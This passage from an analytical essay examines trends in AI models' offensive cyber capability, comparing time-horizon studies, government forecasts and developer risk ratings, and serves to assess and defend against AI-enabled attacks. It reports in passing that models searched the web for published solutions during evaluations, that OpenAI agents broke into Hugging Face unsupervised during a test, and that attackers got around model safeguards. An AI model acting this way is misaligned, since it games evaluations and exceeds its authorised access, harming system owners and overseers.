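Peters found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software work. Peters suggested that the gap arose because the human times came from elite competition teams, who are faster than the developers METR hired, and because attacks are more brittle than programming, since one wrong step can end them with little feedback.

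Peters also forecast that the horizon could reach a full week "in a little over five years". But the rounded figures imply about four and a half years for a calendar week and just over three and a half for a 40-hour working week.

### Why do the trend lines disagree?

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a similar study in 2026, based on 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

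Both studies begin with GPT-2 in 2019, but Peters's doubling time is about half of Lyptus's for the whole period. Working backwards from six minutes at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, shorter than any task Peters used, while Lyptus put it at 30 seconds. A trend that starts in 2019 therefore depends heavily on how a study treats old models that fail almost everything, which is a good reason to give more weight to trends that start in 2024.

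Peters's trend would have reached three hours in mid-2027, but Lyptus measured three hours in models available by spring 2026. Some of that difference is real progress, and some must come from the methods, since Peters stopped each hacking challenge after 15 or 25 tool uses and took the longest human times from some of the fastest teams in the world.

AISI tracks an 80% horizon on its self-contained challenges. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

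| Study | Success rate | Limit per task | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on hacking challenges | About 5 months since 2019 | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | 50% | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| AISI | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 8 months, revised to 4.7 | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

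Over two years, horizons would grow eightfold with the earlier doubling time of 8 months, but 34-fold with the revised estimate of 4.7 months. AISI checked the newer estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which moved it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. These checks support the estimate of past growth, but they don't capture how much new models can change it. The February revision was several times larger than the range AISI found by leaving models out.

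AISI's 32-step range, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours, gives a rough idea of how far off an extrapolation could be. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, the 80% horizon would reach 20 hours in late 2029 if it doubled every eight months, and in early 2028 if it doubled every 4.7 months. But by May 2026, a model had completed the attack in six out of ten runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's true success rate may have been below 80% and it could use 40 times as many tokens as AISI allows on the challenges.

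### Where the measurements run out

A model's horizon is estimated from where its success rate falls off as tasks get longer, so it is easiest to measure when the model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones. The newest models in AISI's May update rarely failed. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the challenges that take experts eight hours or more, and AISI's longest challenge takes only 12 hours.

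Results like this put very loose limits on a model's time horizon. A model with an 80% chance on each of six ten-hour tasks would solve all six about 26% of the time. Repeating the runs adds less evidence than it seems to, since a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Six solved tasks are therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of either ten hours or a thousand. AISI acknowledges that its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

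AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the new ones can do. In Lyptus's study, raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of progress in that study, an increase of that size would take ten months.

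The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, with only a few timed attempts at the six longest. Peters had measured times for just 40 of the 552 tasks and estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. If every task really took people twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double, the doubling time would stay the same, and AISI's trend would reach any given length 4.7 months sooner. Uneven errors would distort the trend more. If analysts overestimated the times for long tasks only, recent models would look better than they are, and horizons would seem to double faster than they do.

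Public tasks are also a problem because models may have seen the solutions during training. Peters also found models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their internet access.

In November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced plans to address several of these weaknesses by running each task three to five times, adding tests based on real software flaws and paying a security professional to estimate task times. They wrote that the purpose of measuring horizons is "legibility", since a policymaker can understand a statement such as "current models can sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time". They did not expect horizons to settle how dangerous models are. Legibility is a reasonable argument for using horizons to describe progress, but it also makes the figures easy to extrapolate too far.

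### When would a dependable agent arrive?

A trend in the 50% horizon gives the date when a model will complete an attack of a certain length half the time. A more reliable agent arrives later, and the delay depends on the shape of the success curve. If the shape stays the same and horizons keep doubling every D months, then

delay = D × log₂(50% horizon / horizon at the higher success rate)

Suppose a new model completes attacks that would take a human 20 hours half the time. Under a constant hazard rate, its 99% horizon is 1/69 of its 50% horizon, so it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 17 minutes or less. For the 99% horizon to reach 20 hours, the 50% horizon has to grow 69-fold, to about 1,380 hours. That takes 6.1 doublings, or about 29 months if each takes 4.7 months.

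Under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the lowest value Hamilton found for leading models, the 50% horizon must instead grow about 1,160-fold. This takes 10.2 doublings, or about 48 months. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for AISI's earlier doubling time.

| Success rate | 4.7-month doubling, constant hazard | 4.7-month doubling, κ = 0.6 | 8-month doubling, constant hazard | 8-month doubling, κ = 0.6 |
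|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 months | 13 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 21 months | 22 months | 36 months |
| 99% | 29 months | 48 months | 49 months | 81 months |

These figures are not predictions. The 99% row depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured, and using another curve that fits the data about as well can change the date substantially. On METR's data, the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. At 4.7 months per doubling, that difference shifts the date by about 20 months.

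The calculation also assumes that the 99% horizon grows at the same pace as the 50% horizon. In November 2025, AISI found the same doubling time for its 50% and 80% horizons, but this is weak evidence about 99%. Developers might remove the occasional mistakes that matter most at 99% without making models much better at long tasks, which would shorten the delay. If some targets require an ability that models lack, the delay could be much longer, and more of the same progress might not help.

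Results on a single network can also change far more abruptly than a trend suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every run on AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release by early September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. If AISI ran Sol about ten times, the smallest increase in success rate reasonably compatible with these results is from 31% to 72%. Under a constant hazard rate with a 4.7-month doubling time, even that increase would take almost nine months.

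Some attackers don't need 99% reliability. For a criminal who can profit from an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the relevant date is when agents reach 5%, well before they reach 50%.

### What government analysts predicted

The clearest dated forecasts come from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC assigns fixed probability ranges to its terms: "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. This makes its forecasts easier to check than most, although the events it forecasts are often loosely defined.

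The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, said that the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". That forecast held up. The best models of early 2024 could barely complete AISI's beginner-level tasks, and the first well-documented campaign in which AI did most of the work came in September 2025.

A more specific judgement in the same assessment did worse. The analysts expected that over the next two years AI would give skilled attackers "minimal uplift" in lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network) and give novices none. Within that period, a state-sponsored group used Claude for lateral movement and other stages of its attack, according to Peters and Payne's summary of the 2025 espionage campaign. They also describe an extortion campaign from the same year, in which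 an attacker with little skill used Claude against at least 17 organisations, for tasks ranging from collecting login details to writing ransom notes.

The NCSC's analysts had expected sophisticated attacks to require good training data and considerable expertise in AI, but the espionage group used a commercial model that anyone could subscribe to. The NCSC had written that data and expertise might matter less as better models spread, and it had explicitly assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI. Made-up results in the model's output later held attackers back, rather than the lack of data and expertise that the NCSC had identified as the main obstacle.

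In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027, and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

Whether this intrusion proves the NCSC wrong depends partly on what "advanced" means, which the NCSC didn't define. The intrusion was fully automated and ended with administrator-level access and stolen data. But it was an unintended result of a test, and the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would develop. In the deliberate attacks described earlier, the public evidence either shows people making decisions or leaves their role unclear. On a strict reading, the forecast could therefore still come true.

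Even on a looser reading, a single event is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance, because it favours one who said 70% by only a little more than two to one. The NCSC's statement that people would need to remain in the loop looks worse, since it gave no probability and the Hugging Face agents operated without them. The NCSC did at least warn in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

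Some of its other predictions from May 2025 look accurate. It predicted that criminals were highly likely to get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then offer the results as a service. By November 2026 it was describing attackers who combined software built for authorised testing with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

### Has the predicted wave of attacks arrived?

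In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were releasing fixes at record rates by September, the first sign of this change, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, repeated the warning in early November, when the agency published its annual review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne on a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He attributed the risk to old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, not to new methods of attack. As evidence of faster discovery, he noted that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system,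 had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they could not already get. The advantage was speed, scale, persistence and lower cost.

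The June warning has partly come true, and within the predicted months. The NCSC published no count, so it is impossible to tell how far. Attacks that use AI can rise without a rise in attacks overall, since existing criminals may just be changing their tools. Investigators who have started looking for signs of AI will also find more of them. "AI-assisted" covers everything from a person with a coding agent to a campaign that nobody supervises, so the rise is weak evidence of how often agents finish attacks alone.

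The NCSC's next forecast is that AI-powered malware will hit UK infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. Horne's version, in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, is that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale across critical national infrastructure". This forecast is specific about the targets and the weaknesses but not about autonomy. It would come true even if people directed every attack and AI only sped them up, so a correct forecast would not show whether agents had become reliable enough to work alone.

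### Reactions to the December result

AISI built its hardest range with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. When AISI published the results on December 1, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" but that the models "blew through them the first time we tested" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

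This was AISI's third upward surprise of 2026, after the February revision of its doubling time and the models that exceeded the new trend in spring. AISI now describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Three surprises in the same direction suggest that its expectations have been too cautious, although the evidence comes from a small number of models and tests. The range would have seemed much harder in July, when the newest OpenAI model could not solve it.

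The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency's advice was familiar but more urgent. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. In May 2025, the NCSC had said that attackers took days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and that it expected AI to shorten that time further.

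This advice goes beyond what the range tested. Because of the configuration mistake, the results show little about how well the models would break in from the internet, the stage that reduced exposure makes harder. Fast updates fix known flaws but not those a model discovers itself. The advice is still sensible, even if the range overstated the danger, because attackers in the NCSC's reports mostly use old weaknesses.

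OpenAI had reached its own conclusion before AISI published. Under its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them, across many hardened critical systems and without human help. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

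OpenAI moved through its ratings quickly. It first treated a model as "High", the level below "Critical", in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

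The evidence OpenAI published in September mainly concerned individual exploits. GPT-6 Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. AISI's range is closer to the threshold's other condition, a complete attack. AISI said its results supported the rating of both Astra models. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but "hardened" can describe very different systems.

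Neither condition sets a minimum success rate. A model could qualify by succeeding once in many attempts, so the rating measures peak capability. That suits a developer deciding on safeguards, since one successful attack on a critical system could be a disaster. But the rating is a poor guide to when campaigns will become practical, because that also depends on how often the model succeeds and what each attempt costs.

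OpenAI had some commercial reason to advertise a powerful model, but the rating also led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to restrict advanced security work at first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran its tests with such safeguards switched off, so the December results may show what most attackers could do at some later date rather than in December.

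### Will defended networks delay practical campaigns?

The main argument for later dates is that the tests behind the trend lines leave out most of what protects a real network. No defenders monitored AISI's range, and its horizon challenges have none either. AISI writes that its evidence does not show how these capabilities "will translate against defended, real-world systems". GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion, so one of the skills that would matter most against a security team seems to be improving slowly.

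The NCSC's account of recent attacks partly supports this view. If agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, an organisation that has fixed them is much safer. Martin summarises the NCSC's position as saying that established security practices are not obsolete, but that AI has reduced "the margin for error" for organisations that neglect them.

But defenders may not keep their present advantage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to Martin, Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. Martin also notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests last summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The owners of those systems had defences, but these did not cover mistakes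 the owners had missed.

Faster agents could also weaken defences that depend on noticing an attack in time. In the earlier example, where defenders have a 5% chance of stopping an attack in each hour, an agent that makes no fatal mistakes has to finish in about two hours to succeed 90% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra still took far longer than that on AISI's range, but it took almost two-thirds less time than its predecessor. A comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend, and working faster might set off more alarms. Time horizons wouldn't reflect gains in agent speed, because they measure tasks by how long humans take to do them.

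Limited access to the most capable models may delay campaigns more than defence does, at least for ordinary criminals. Lyptus found that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. The gap could be wider for complete attacks, since neither of the two open models AISI tested on its older 32-step range finished it.

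The date is also unlikely to be the same for every target. In May 2025, the NCSC judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. A bank with a security team on duty all night has protection that AISI's range lacked, but a small company with outdated software and nobody reading its alerts may be easier to attack than the range was.
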